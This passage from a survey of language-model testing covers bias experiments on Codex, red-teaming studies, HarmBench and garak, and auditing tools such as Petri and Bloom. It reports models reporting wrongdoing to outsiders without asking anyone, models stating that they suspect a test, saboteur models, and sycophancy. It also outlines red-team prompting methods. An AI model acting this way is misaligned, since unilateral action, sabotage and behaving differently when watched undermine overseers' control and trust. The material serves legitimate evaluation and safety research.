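On average, the planted line appeared in 81% of Codex's outputs, compared with 4.5% when it wasn't planted. CodeGen reproduced the line 70.7% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 25.6% to between 1.5% and 11.0%.

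The test only loosely resembles the original experiment on human framing, in which people read two descriptions of one choice without first seeing an unrelated problem. This difference hardly matters for finding the fault, because the human bias suggested what to look for, and the evidence comes from the model's outputs.

### Anchors, habits and misleading names

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay too close to the first number they see. In a classic experiment, people estimated what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% if the experimenters had first asked whether the share was above or below 10%, and 45% if they had asked about 65%.

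To test Codex, Jones and Steinhardt wrote an anchor function that began like the correct solution but then used a faulty loop that only printed each input. They placed it before the real task and also supplied the correct opening lines. When they supplied at least one such line, Codex included the start of the faulty loop in 32% to 61% of its solutions and the print command in 26% to 44%. It often combined these with its own code rather than copying the whole anchor. Between 3% and 11% of all outputs were correct solutions that contained the loop, so including it did not always make a solution wrong.

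The next experiment drew on the availability heuristic, by which people judge how common something is from how easily examples come to mind. Jones and Steinhardt guessed that Codex would fall back on whatever programmers write most often. They assumed, without counting examples in the training data, that programmers more often square numbers and then add them, as in calculating a distance, than add first and then square the sum. Across 12 such pairs of operations, accuracy was 50% with the usual order and 17% with the reverse. When reversing the order caused an error, Codex wrote the usual version 75% of the time. These percentages rest on very few cases.

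Attribute substitution means answering an easier question than the one asked. To test for it, researchers told Codex to write a function that adds its inputs but to give it a misleading name, such as `product_plus_2`. Codex had solved all the tasks without the misleading name, but its accuracy fell to between 4.4% and 4.6% when the name was added. Depending on where the name appeared, 52% to 80% of the programs did what it suggested.

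They then used attribute substitution to look for errors that would do real damage. They asked Codex for a program to delete only the files that use every software package on a list. Checking for every package takes more work than checking for one, so they suspected Codex would take a shortcut and write a program that deletes any file using one of the packages. With one or two packages on the list, Codex wrote a correct program for 90% of the prompts. With three or more, for at least 80% of the prompts it wrote a program that would delete the wrong files. As the list grew, more of the faulty programs checked only the first package.

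A user might run such a program without noticing anything wrong, because it would search the right folder, look for a package that was on the list, and delete some files the user did want to delete. A random bug would be more likely to stop the program from running.

### Telling a predicted error from confusion

A drop in accuracy alone is weak evidence for any particular explanation, because unfamiliar text can disrupt a model for many reasons. An experimenter who measured only the fall from 32.9% to 2.4% would know that the extra function did harm but not how. If the planted line had appeared in 5% of outputs, about as often as when it was not planted, the guess about irrelevant material would have been wrong, even with the same fall in accuracy.

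The experiment with misleading names shows the value of checking the outputs as well as the accuracy. When Jones and Steinhardt put the name in the written description, 4.4% of programs were correct, 80.0% followed the name and 15.6% failed in some other way. When they put the name first, 4.6% were correct, but only 51.7% followed the name and 43.7% failed in other ways. Attribute substitution explains most of the failures in the first arrangement and just over half in the second, a difference that can't be seen in the accuracy figures.

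This check also turns a set of failure cases into something closer to a failure mode, because the experimenter states the shared error before seeing the outputs and so isn't tempted to invent a pattern afterwards. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) takes the same precaution for nine biases, describing in writing what a biased response would look like for each.

The mark still does not show the cause. Jones and Steinhardt point out that in public code, a function left as a stub may well follow another stub. A model trained to predict the next piece of code could repeat `pass` because that is the most likely continuation, without any human-like bias. Whatever the cause, a user who wanted a working function does not get one.

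### Human biases in newer models

OpenAI retired Codex and the GPT-3 versions of that period long ago, so their failure rates are only of historical interest. Jones and Steinhardt's experiments on GPT-3 were also limited. In one, they asked it questions such as how long the Mississippi is, and gave it an anchor, a number 50% above or below the true answer. Its estimate moved towards the anchor 42.9% of the time and away from it 10.7% of the time, but 32.1% of the outputs were gibberish.

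Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) later used the approach on a much larger scale in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, testing 30 biases in 20 models. For each bias, they wrote two versions of a question, identical except for the element meant to trigger the bias, and had GPT-4o fill in details from 200 management scenarios. This gave them 30,000 tests. In one test, a marketing manager decides what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service, and the second version first asks whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%.

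For most biases, the score is the difference between the model's two choices divided by the larger one, and it is positive for a shift in the same direction as the human bias. A move from 3 to 6 on a seven-point scale in that direction scores 0.5. The average was 0.41 for framing and 0.39 for anchoring, and every bias appeared in at least some models. The signs are essential to this result because a simulated model that chose at random averaged about zero with them included, but 0.54 when Malberg and colleagues ignored them, higher than any real model.

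In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) collected over 2.8 million responses from 45 models to scenarios written by hand with psychologists. Averaged over eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for a tiny version of Qwen2.5. They didn't compare each answer with one given to a neutral version of the scenario, so some of the tiny model's "biased" answers may have been guesses.

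Newer models' biases look less like people's. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, repeatedly ran 30 of Malberg and colleagues' tests, covering six biases, on seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Only anchoring shifted answers in the same direction as in people. Framing shifted all seven models' answers the opposite way, by an average of 0.336 on a scale from −1 to 1. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably reduce the biases. With only five tests per bias, just the anchoring and framing results were statistically reliable, and Kraishan cannot say whether the contrast with the 2024 results comes from the models, the choice of tests or the scoring.

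In the framing tests, an irrelevant change of wording substantially affects the models' answers but does not produce the pattern seen in humans. A tester who looked only for that pattern would conclude that the models have no problem with framing, and would miss a weakness different from the suspected one.

Other biases have weakened in some models. People often rate a detailed description, such as "bank teller and feminist", as more probable than "bank teller" alone, which is an error because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-5 made this error in 18.8% of its judgements and people made it in 58.5% of theirs.

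Anchoring on a number in the prompt now varies greatly between different companies' models. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) asked models to find the errors in a passage and sometimes included a false error count in the prompt. When the count was too low, GPT-5.4 followed it even more closely than the older GPT-4o did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also followed it, while the Gemini models hardly reacted.

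An anchor may also be useful information. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that anchors had no effect on the typical answer of gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, to general-knowledge questions. When asked about an invented quantity, the model gave almost exactly the anchor. But using the only number in the prompt is arguably reasonable when the model has no other information. A test of anchoring therefore needs questions that the model can answer at least roughly without the anchor.

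For code, the closest successor to the Codex experiments is *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), which examines how models judge whether a program has a security flaw. Framing had the strongest and most consistent effect on their judgments. Anchoring had the second strongest effect, moving six of the eight models in the expected direction and the GPT model in the opposite direction.

It is harder to say how often such triggers occur in use. *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (2026) reports a search of developers' real coding prompts for wording that might induce a bias. The search found framing cues in 0.47% of the prompts and anchoring cues in 0.11%. These are minimum figures, because it covered only selected kinds of cue.

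### Someone has to suspect the weakness

All these experiments depend on a person thinking of the weakness first. In Ribeiro and colleagues' controlled study, the six participants without help tested vocabulary, synonyms, typos and occasionally who did what to whom. None of them tested negation, pronouns or the order of events, where the same model had some of its highest failure rates. The list prompted the other participants to test these, but only because Ribeiro and colleagues had already thought of them. The Microsoft team found gaps in Ribeiro and colleagues' own tests.

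Borrowing from psychology gives testers a longer list of weaknesses to look for. Malberg and colleagues started from 188 named biases and chose 30, mainly by how often management publications mentioned them, which leaves over 150 without a test. Even a complete set would cover only mistakes that people make. Kraishan calls the catalogue of human biases "the wrong checklist" for auditing models whose answers shift in the opposite direction from people's. Jones and Steinhardt accept that models may also err in ways that no known system does. Human psychology gives testers no guidance on where to look for those errors.

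## Automated tests for harmful conduct, 2022 to 2026

Developers also need to know whether a model will insult a user, reveal private data or help with a crime. Tests for such failures seldom have reference answers, so a person or a program has to judge each reply. Developers call deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave "red teaming", after military exercises in which some of an army's own people play the enemy.

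### Thirty-nine thousand attempts by people

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) records what people can do without automation. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asked them to "make the AI behave badly" in open conversation. After each message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The workers made 38,961 attempts.

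The workers did not know which of twelve models they were talking to. The models came in three sizes, with four versions of each. The first version had no safeguard, and the second had learned from 14 example conversations in which an assistant behaved well. The third generated 16 replies to each message and showed the worker only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful. The developers had used the scoring model's ratings to train the fourth.

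Only the models trained on the scores became harder to provoke as they got larger. The filtered models were the hardest to provoke overall, though often because they gave evasive replies. The 14 examples made little difference, which surprised the team because the same safeguard had done well in its earlier tests. Those tests used fixed prompts, which are easier to withstand than people who can adapt to a model's replies.

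Human-written attacks are also expensive and repetitive. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, and at that rate the whole set would cost between $58,000 and $74,000. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attempts. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term, changing its subject and first letter each time. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to obtain harmful programs, although the models had been trained partly on Python code.

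People also disagreed about what counted as success. Three reviewers each rated 1,000 of the attempts. Agreement between them and the original worker was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the team reduced the five-point ratings to success or failure, but a classifier trained on such ratings still has no consistent standard to learn.

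### One model questions another

A team at DeepMind had already automated this work by February 2022. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop in which one model writes a question, the target model answers it, and a classifier decides whether the answer is harmful. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a large DeepMind model, and Gopher also wrote the questions. The classifier was a smaller version of Gopher that the team had trained on conversations from an earlier project with human testers.

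The researchers generated half a million different questions by giving Gopher the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and letting it continue. The classifier flagged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies as offensive, which gave 18,444 failure cases. In a sample, it judged only 2.3% of the generated questions offensive, compared with 36% of the questions from the human testers. The automated search was therefore better at finding harmless questions that an ordinary user might ask and that drew an offensive reply.

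The team then tried to raise the discovery rate, most effectively through reinforcement learning, which rewarded the questioning model when the classifier rated a reply as likely to be offensive. The discovery rate passed 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" Because variety earned no reward in either case, the model kept reusing one productive idea, much as the crowdworkers had with their template.

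Perez and colleagues limited this by penalising the questioning model for drifting away from its original way of writing. With a stronger penalty, its questions were about as varied and effective as those of the paid human testers. But they measured variety by overlap in wording, so two questions expressing the same idea in different words would count as different.

No method was best at both, so a tester who wants to cover many situations would choose the plain list, and one who wants to imitate a determined attacker would accept the repetition.

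### From flagged replies to failure modes

To find patterns in the 18,444 failures, the team averaged the embeddings of the words in each question and sorted the questions into 100 clusters. Questions in one cluster asked what the chatbot would do in a day without rules or consequences, and the chatbot went along with the premise. Questions in another asked about embarrassing moments and drew vulgar answers. Because the clusters were based only on the questions, someone still had to read the replies to see what had gone wrong.

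The team also listed the phrases that appeared most often in offensive replies. One was "this joke", which led the team to a joke about dyslexic people that occurs 546 times in Gopher's training data. This repetition was a likely cause of the offensive replies containing that phrase, and a fix would be to remove the joke before training the next model.

Of the 100 phrases on that list, 37 never appeared in the human testers' conversations. Perez and colleagues take this as evidence that automated tests find failures that people miss. But some of the difference must come from quantity, since the human project produced about 5,000 conversations and the automated project produced half a million.

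The method can find only the replies that its classifier flags. For some harms, the team could use a simple text search instead. One such search found 1,709 replies that repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training data. When the questions asked for a telephone number, 3,206 of 100,000 replies included one. Some of the numbers were real, and in one case the chatbot gave a hospital's number as its own.

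In December 2022, a team at Anthropic led by Ethan Perez had models write 154 entire test sets. To test for a trait, such as a wish to avoid being shut down, a model wrote statements that someone with the trait would accept or reject. A model then filtered out statements that did not fit their label. Crowdworkers found the remaining items highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels, much higher than the agreement on red-team attempts. The tests revealed, among other things, that larger models more often repeated a user's opinions back to them. But the crowdworkers' agreement shows only that the items were clear, not that a model's answers about resisting shutdown predict what it would do.

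### A fixed list of harms

By early 2024 there were many automated attacks but no standard way to compare them. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers. Even the maximum reply length that testers set could change the result by up to 30%.

HarmBench therefore fixes the length, the scoring and the list of harms. The list contains 510 behaviours that the team wrote by hand, guided by AI companies' usage policies. For a behaviour y, an attack method produces N prompts, x₁ to x_N. The target model f replies to each, and a classifier c returns 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The attack success rate is

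(1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

which is a discovery rate.

For most behaviours, the classifier is a language model that Mazeika and colleagues trained. It counts a clear attempt as a safety failure even if the result is useless, such as a malicious program that does not run, because otherwise an incompetent model would look safe. They also tested classifiers on difficult cases, including replies that begin with a refusal and then comply, and found that many earlier classifiers misjudged them.

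The first comparison covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. Every method did poorly against at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one method, so resisting a single kind of attack is weak evidence that a model is safe. Vulnerability did not depend on size within a family of models, but it varied widely between families. Ganguli and colleagues had found that larger models were more resistant among those trained on harmlessness scores, but they had tested only one company's models, against human attackers.

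### Interchangeable probes and detectors

garak, which Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, describe, is a security tool that takes nearly the opposite approach. HarmBench fixes the content of the tests so that scores are comparable. garak fixes how the parts of a test connect and lets users change the content.

Each probe sends prompts designed to expose one kind of failure, and a detector examines the replies. A third kind of module can alter the prompts, for example by paraphrasing them, and a fourth connects garak to the system the user wants to test. Because these parts are separate, a new probe works with every system, and a user can improve a detector without rewriting the probes. One probe asks for programming help, and its detector checks whether the software packages in the reply exist. If a model often recommends a package that does not exist, a criminal could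 publish malware under that name.

Derczynski and colleagues call it "pointless to attempt to treat garak results as a benchmark", because users configure each run differently and the same reply may be a serious failure in one product and harmless in another. They add that fixed sets of prompts lose value as developers learn to pass them.

garak can also generate new attacks with a small model, GPT-2, that its developers trained on Ganguli and colleagues' conversations. It drew toxic replies from all seven models they tried, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for an open model, OPT 6.7B. GPT-4, at 2.9%, looks worse than GPT-3.5, but with about 100 replies per model the gap amounts to some two replies. Developers had also used the same conversations to make models safer, so some targets may have seen similar attacks in training.

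### Were these the first to use components?

HarmBench and garak, which Bohacek and colleagues count among the first frameworks to use components, both break down their results. HarmBench sorts behaviours into seven subjects, such as cybercrime and misinformation, and into four forms, such as requests that come with a picture. On average, attacks succeeded at similar rates across subjects, but the rates for individual models varied considerably by subject. Attacks succeeded more often when a request came with specific background material. garak lets users group results by one of several published lists of risks, and its developers warn that where failures appear concentrated depends on the grouping.

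However, Ganguli and colleagues had already divided harmful conduct by subject in 2022. Their reviewers labelled each of the 1,000 attempts with up to two of 20 topics, and the team compared how successful attempts were across topics. Among the five most common topics, attempts to elicit lying, cheating and other non-violent misconduct succeeded relatively often. Reviewers also frequently used the label "Other", which suggests that the list was incomplete. So HarmBench and garak were early standard tools, but they were not the first to use components, even among tests for harm. Their components also describe the request and give little information about why the model complied.

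### An auditor that plays every part

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an openly available tool that tests what models do when they have a job, access to files and time to act. A chatbot's reply to one prompt is weak evidence of how a model will behave in such situations.

A researcher writes a short description of a scenario, called a seed. An auditor model plans the test and simulates everything the target model interacts with, including the user and software tools. The auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores each transcript on qualities such as deception and flattery, and people read the transcripts with the most worrying scores. They can revise the scenario and run it again.

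The first trial used 111 seeds on 14 models. In one surprising failure, models working for fictional organisations found evidence of wrongdoing in the files, and some tried to report it to outsiders without asking anyone. Anthropic then changed one element of the scenario at a time. Reports became much rarer when the instructions no longer gave the model freedom to act on its own, and they also fell when the organisation's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing. But some models tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in sweets. They seem to have been following the pattern of a whistleblower story, much as GPT-3 followed a story pattern in its tales of a fatal drink.

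Anthropic's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic had designed the test and called the results provisional. It later handed Petri to a non-profit, Meridian Labs, and explained in its announcement of the third version that it wanted others to see the tool's results as neutral. Meridian Labs develops *Inspect Petri* with the red team of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the tool now offers more than 170 seeds.

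### Measuring one behaviour at a time

Petri is meant for exploring. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, December 2025) measures a behaviour that researchers already have in mind. The user describes the behaviour, and one model works out what would count as an example, invents scenarios and plays them out with the target model. A judge model then scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and Bloom reports the share that score at least 7.

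The team tested 16 models for four behaviours, including committing sabotage when instructed to and encouraging users' delusions. It generated 300 conversations for each combination of model and behaviour, or 19,200 in total, about half as many as Ganguli and colleagues collected from people. The team devised and generated the tests in a few days.

Nobody knows how often these models misbehave, so the team checked Bloom on models with known faults. They gave models hidden instructions to show one of ten quirks, such as flattery or increasing cheerfulness, and compared them with ordinary versions. Bloom clearly separated the two for nine of the ten quirks. It didn't for self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. This is a fairly easy test, because a quirk that comes from an instruction is probably more obvious than one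 learned in training.

Gupta and colleagues also labelled 40 transcripts by hand. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked them much as people did, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean an identical order). But the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of this model and one other. They also advise against using Bloom to check whether code works or a solution is correct, a problem that other automated searches address.

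Bloom's percentage is another discovery rate, because it depends heavily on which model conducts the test. With GPT-5 in that role, the increasingly cheerful model scored about one point higher than the ordinary one, but the gap was about six points when other models ran the test. A developer who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that nothing was wrong.

### Targets that recognise a test

A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In Bloom's trials, four of the 16 models repeatedly produced text stating that they were being tested or that something about the situation seemed false. They were Grok 4 and three of Anthropic's newest models at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

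Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of clues that can make a model suspect it is being tested. Some are part of the scenario, such as giving the model unusual authority, and a tester cannot remove them without removing the test. Others come from poor staging, such as a user who behaves implausibly or an obviously planted temptation. To reduce the second kind, the developers rewrote the seeds with more concrete detail and added a classifier that checks each message from the auditor and has it rewritten if it looks unrealistic.

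On Claude models, the new seeds alone cut the rate of stated suspicion by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These figures exclude suspicion that a model doesn't put into words. Anthropic expects the changes to reduce that too but has no concrete evidence of how much.

Most models misbehaved about as often after the changes as before. Perhaps their suspicions had not affected their conduct much, or perhaps they still had suspicions that they did not state. Several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but this is not clear evidence of restraint. When the developers read the transcripts, they found that some models had not noticed the opportunity to misbehave, which now came later and among dull material.

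Petri's third version has an optional extension that tests a model with the standing instructions and surrounding software it has in actual use. Tests can also replay a real event, as the UK AI Security Institute did in 2026 after one of its own tests went wrong.

In 2026, Anthropic tested whether its audit could tell three saboteur models from benign ones, and reading transcripts again revealed what automated scores had missed. The automated auditing agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A human auditor who reviewed some of the material by hand supplied the evidence against the other two. The auditor was more than 97% confident that the saboteurs were working against the company, and less than 50% confident that the benign models were. Three saboteurs are too few to estimate a detection rate.

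### Looking for rare misconduct

A popular model has far more conversations than any test can include, so a failure too rare to appear in testing can still reach many users. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) extends Bloom to search for such failures. The auditor model revises its approach based on the scores of earlier conversations. The software also changes how it samples the target's replies so that the behaviour being tested for appears more often, while excluding wording that the unaltered model would almost never produce.

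BLOOM-WILT drew higher scores than Bloom in 30 of the 32 combinations of four small open models and eight behaviours. In the tests of whether Qwen3.5-4B would encourage self-harm, only the search method changed. The judge's average score was 23.5% of the maximum when Bloom tried each of 100 scenarios once, 51% when Bloom made eight rounds of attempts and kept one high-scoring conversation for each scenario, and 100% with BLOOM-WILT.

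More searching can also change which model looks safer. With Bloom, Qwen3.5-4B seemed over 30 points safer than Llama-3.2-3B on three behaviours, including dangerous medical advice, but with BLOOM-WILT the two were equally unsafe.

None of these scores measures how often the behaviour occurs in use, so a developer cannot tell from them alone which problem users would meet sooner. Skapars and Manino counted how many ordinary replies they had to sample per scenario before the best ones scored as highly as a single reply found by the altered sampling. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, this took between 11 and 898 samples. For Qwen3.5-4B, the altered sampling raised the scores for political bias and encouragement of self-harm by similar amounts, 48 and 44 points, but political bias took 63 ordinary samples to match and encouragement of self-harm took 898.

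The same judge model selected the conversations and scored them, which could inflate the results, but BLOOM-WILT had a similar lead in a re-evaluation with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method has not yet been tested on a large model. It also needs the probabilities the target assigns to each possible next piece of text, which developers have for their own models but outsiders who receive only the text of the replies do not.

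## Models that search for another model's errors, 2022 to 2025

Perez and colleagues showed in 2022 that one language model could write questions that drew offensive replies from another. Ordinary mistakes are harder to find this way. An offensive reply is a failure whatever the question was, but to show that a model got a geometry problem wrong, the tester needs a problem that makes sense and must know the right answer. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers tried several ways to get the right answers. They also gave their searches different goals, which strongly affected what each search found.

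### AdaTest: a model suggests and a person chooses

With CheckList, people had to think of the tests themselves. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, a tool that uses GPT-3 to write tests. The user begins with a few tests on one topic, such as sentences that a sentiment classifier should not call negative. AdaTest puts seven of them into a prompt, and GPT-3 typically writes 25 to 150 more. AdaTest then runs the new tests on the target model and sorts them by how badly the model fails. The user reads only the top few and keeps the valid ones, which can then go into the next prompt.

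The user's judgement matters because many suggestions are bad tests. In one session, GPT-3 suggested "I am tired of being silenced" as a sentence that should not be classified as negative. The classifier correctly labelled it negative.

Each round builds on the tests the user kept, so the search can start from a test the model passes and move towards one it fails. One user started with "This is not good", which the classifier scored 0 for "positive". "I didn't think the pizza was any good" scored 0.28, the same complaint about Thai escargot scored 0.6, and "I didn't think the eggs were very good" scored 0.94.

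Ribeiro and Lundberg asked ten people with a background in language processing to find failures in Microsoft's sentiment service and in GPT-2's sentence completions. In eight-minute sessions, they found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. CheckList's published tests had covered some of the same topics, and Microsoft's service had failed at most 4% of them. Many of the new failures depended on small variations that a template would miss. For instance, the service rated "I really liked this place" as positive but "I really like this place" as neutral.

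In a second study, 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political statements that a commercial filter would label toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with a tool that only showed the filter's score as they typed. Some of the gain came from practice, because everyone used the simpler tool first, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most. The participants also wrote statements for the opposite political side. People on that side were only half as likely to accept these as something they might post as they were to accept statements by their own members, so who uses the tool still limits what it can find.

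AdaTest also retests a model after a repair. Training a classifier on neutral sentences about immigration that it had misclassified led it to call even "I oppose the Muslim ban" neutral. Another round of testing exposed this new fault, and more training fixed it. Jia and Liang's retraining had also created a new fault, as their model learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph. For a model that detects duplicate questions, training on data from several AdaTest rounds raised accuracy on a difficult outside test set from 44.4% to 53.8%, while training on CheckList's templates lowered it to 32.9%.

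The survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024) describes AdaTest++, a successor to AdaTest that still keeps a person in charge and draws on people's ability to organise their findings and test hypotheses about them.

### AutoDetect: an exam that adapts to the candidate

*AutoDetect* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) removed the person from the search. GPT-4 plays three roles, Examiner, Questioner and Assessor, and tests a target model on following instructions, high-school mathematics and Python programming.

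The Examiner receives a description of the task and divides the task into categories, each with several "knowledge points" to test. For each point, the Questioner writes five opening questions. The target model answers them, and GPT-4 writes a reference answer to each question and scores the target's response against it from 1 to 10. The Questioner then has ten more turns. In each turn, it receives earlier questions ranked by score and is told to write a new one that the target would answer badly.

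The Assessor then reads the low-scoring cases and proposes a knowledge point that the list lacks. The Examiner adds it only if it is important and sufficiently different from the existing points, and the Questioner then starts writing questions about it. The cycle ends when the Assessor has nothing to add. The knowledge points tested therefore differ from model to model. In role-play tests, for example, the Assessor added financial scenarios for Llama 2 7B and satirical ones for GPT-3.5.

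Cheng and colleagues measure the result with an identification success rate:

identification success rate = responses scored below 4 ÷ all responses scored.

GPT-4 had instructions to give a wrong answer no more than 3, so this is a discovery rate.

| Target model | Instructions | Mathematics | Python | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.3% | 88.8% | 74.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% | 36.1% |
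| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.2% | 43.8% | 29.9% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.2% | 38.7% | 15.7% | 21.5% |

Those models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the rates are not evidence about current models. Some of the failures were on simple problems. Mistral Large calculated the largest angle of a triangle with sides 7, 24 and 25 as 82.82 degrees, but it is a right angle, since 7² + 24² = 25². GPT-3.5 gave 21 as the tenth term of the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, but 21 is the eighth term and the tenth is 55. Another published failure is less convincing because the question asked for a function that turns a Python set into a list in the set's original order, and Python sets do not keep an order.

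When the team repeated the search on Llama 2 7B, its success rate for instructions stayed between 43.3% and 47.7%, but the problems found varied from run to run. A single run is therefore better evidence of how often the search succeeds than of the full range of the model's errors.

### Why searching finds more failures

The hotel chain's booking assistant can show how such a search works. Suppose guests ask it about three topics. Room totals make up 80% of their questions, and the assistant gets 5% of those wrong. Cancellation terms make up 18%, with 10% wrong. Stays that run past the end of a month make up 2%, with 60% wrong. The assistant's failure rate in everyday use is

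0.80 × 5% + 0.18 × 10% + 0.02 × 60% = 7%.

Three testers have 300 questions each and don't know these figures. One copies the mix in the chain's records, and another divides the questions equally among the topics. The third searches adaptively, asking 20 questions on each topic, seeing 1, 2 and 12 failures, and spending the remaining 240 on month ends. On average, they would get these results:

| How the tester chooses | Room totals | Cancellation | Month ends | Failures found | Discovery rate |
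|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As guests do | 240 | 54 | 6 | 21 | 7% |
| Equally | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 25% |
| Adaptively | 20 | 20 | 260 | 159 | 53% |

With the same assistant and the same number of questions, the adaptive tester finds more than twice as many failures as the tester who divides the questions equally. The adaptive method is therefore the best one for an engineer who wants examples of the month-end fault.

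But if an update makes the assistant get 20% of room totals wrong instead of 5%, the everyday failure rate rises from 7% to 19%. The adaptive tester's first round now finds 4, 2 and 12 failures, so it still asks the other 240 questions about month ends, and the discovery rate rises only from 53% to 54%.

If the engineers instead fix the month-end fault completely, the search moves to cancellation terms and finds 27 failures, so its rate falls from 53% to 9%. Guests would notice a much smaller improvement, because everyday failures fall only from 7% to 5.8%.

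A tester who records each question's topic can correct for the search by weighting each topic's failure rate by its share of real use, which gives 7% again. This correction fails if the search also makes the questions within a topic harder, as AutoDetect's does, because guests ask easier month-end questions than the ones such a search produces.

### Do the failures help to repair a model?

To test whether the failures they found were useful, Cheng and colleagues trained the target models on about 1,000 cases from the search, with reference answers from GPT-4. Llama 2 7B rose from 32.3% to 42.5% on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, and from 18.9% to 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Llama 2 70B had the largest gain, 13.1 points on GSM8K.

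The paper claims improvements of over 10% on several benchmarks, but scores rose by more than 10 points in only three of its 30 combinations of model and measure. The strongest model, Llama 3 70B, gained the least, rising from 76.9% to 79.1% on IFEval and from 92.2% to 92.4% on GSM8K.

Training on GPT-4's answers might help a weaker model even if the questions don't target its weaknesses, so the team also trained Llama 2 7B on questions from other methods. Self-Instruct generates varied tasks without looking for failures, while OPRO and PAIR search for them.

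| Training questions | Discovery rate, instructions | IFEval after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.3% |
| Self-Instruct | 20.4% | 35.7% |
| OPRO | 72.9% | 34.8% |
| PAIR | 62.3% | 37.2% |
| AutoDetect | 56.8% | 42.5% |

The method with the highest discovery rate produced the smallest improvement. OPRO and PAIR kept exploiting the same few weaknesses, much as Perez and colleagues' questioning model kept asking about being invisible, whereas AutoDetect had to work through a list of knowledge points. AutoDetect's rate of 56.8% excludes the easier opening questions; including them gives the 43.3% in the earlier table. Llama 2 7B also improved less from questions that had exposed GPT-3.5's failures than from questions found by testing Llama 2 7B itself, which is further evidence that it matters to target a model's own weaknesses.

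Later rounds of search and training brought smaller gains. Llama 2 13B rose from 34.3% to 43.3% on IFEval after the first round, to 45.4% after the second, and to 47.1% after the third. Meanwhile, the discovery rate fell only from 50.2% to 43.4%, as expected if the search moves on to what the model still gets wrong.

AutoDetect becomes unreliable when the model being tested is as good as GPT-4, because GPT-4 writes the questions, supplies the answers and marks the responses.

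### AutoBencher: difficult, novel and important topics

One way around that limit is to give the examiner information that the candidate lacks. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) let GPT-4 read relevant Wikipedia articles while it wrote questions on history, economics and science. For mathematics, GPT-4 wrote a Python program to calculate each answer. The models under test had neither the articles nor the programs. When GPT-4 wrote economics questions without the articles, at least one model answered every question correctly.

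AutoBencher also has a different goal from AutoDetect. It searches for a topic that separates many models from one another and shows something that existing benchmarks do not. Each topic gets a score:

novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability.

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model, so a topic counts as difficult only if every model does badly on it. Separability is the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean, and the factor of 10 brings it to the same scale as the other terms. To measure novelty, the software predicts each model's accuracy on the topic from its accuracy on existing datasets. Novelty is 1 minus the correlation between the predicted ranking of the models and the actual one, so it is close to 0 when the models rank much as they do on existing datasets.

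A topic gets a score only if it is important enough. For subjects that depend on factual knowledge, this means its Wikipedia article must have at least 500,000 views.

GPT-4 proposes five topics in each of eight rounds, after seeing how accurately a test model answered questions on earlier topics. This feedback made the questions harder. In history, the best model got 10.3% of questions wrong on the human-made datasets, 25.7% on topics chosen without the feedback and 44.0% on topics chosen with it. The method considers novelty and separability only at the end, because they require answers from all 17 models.

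Across history, economics and science, the best model's error rate was on average 22 percentage points higher on AutoBencher's datasets than on the human-made ones, and the correlation with earlier rankings was 27 points lower. For questions in other languages, the reported error rate was lower on AutoBencher's set (11.3%) than on the human-made set (60.6%). A run cost about $15.

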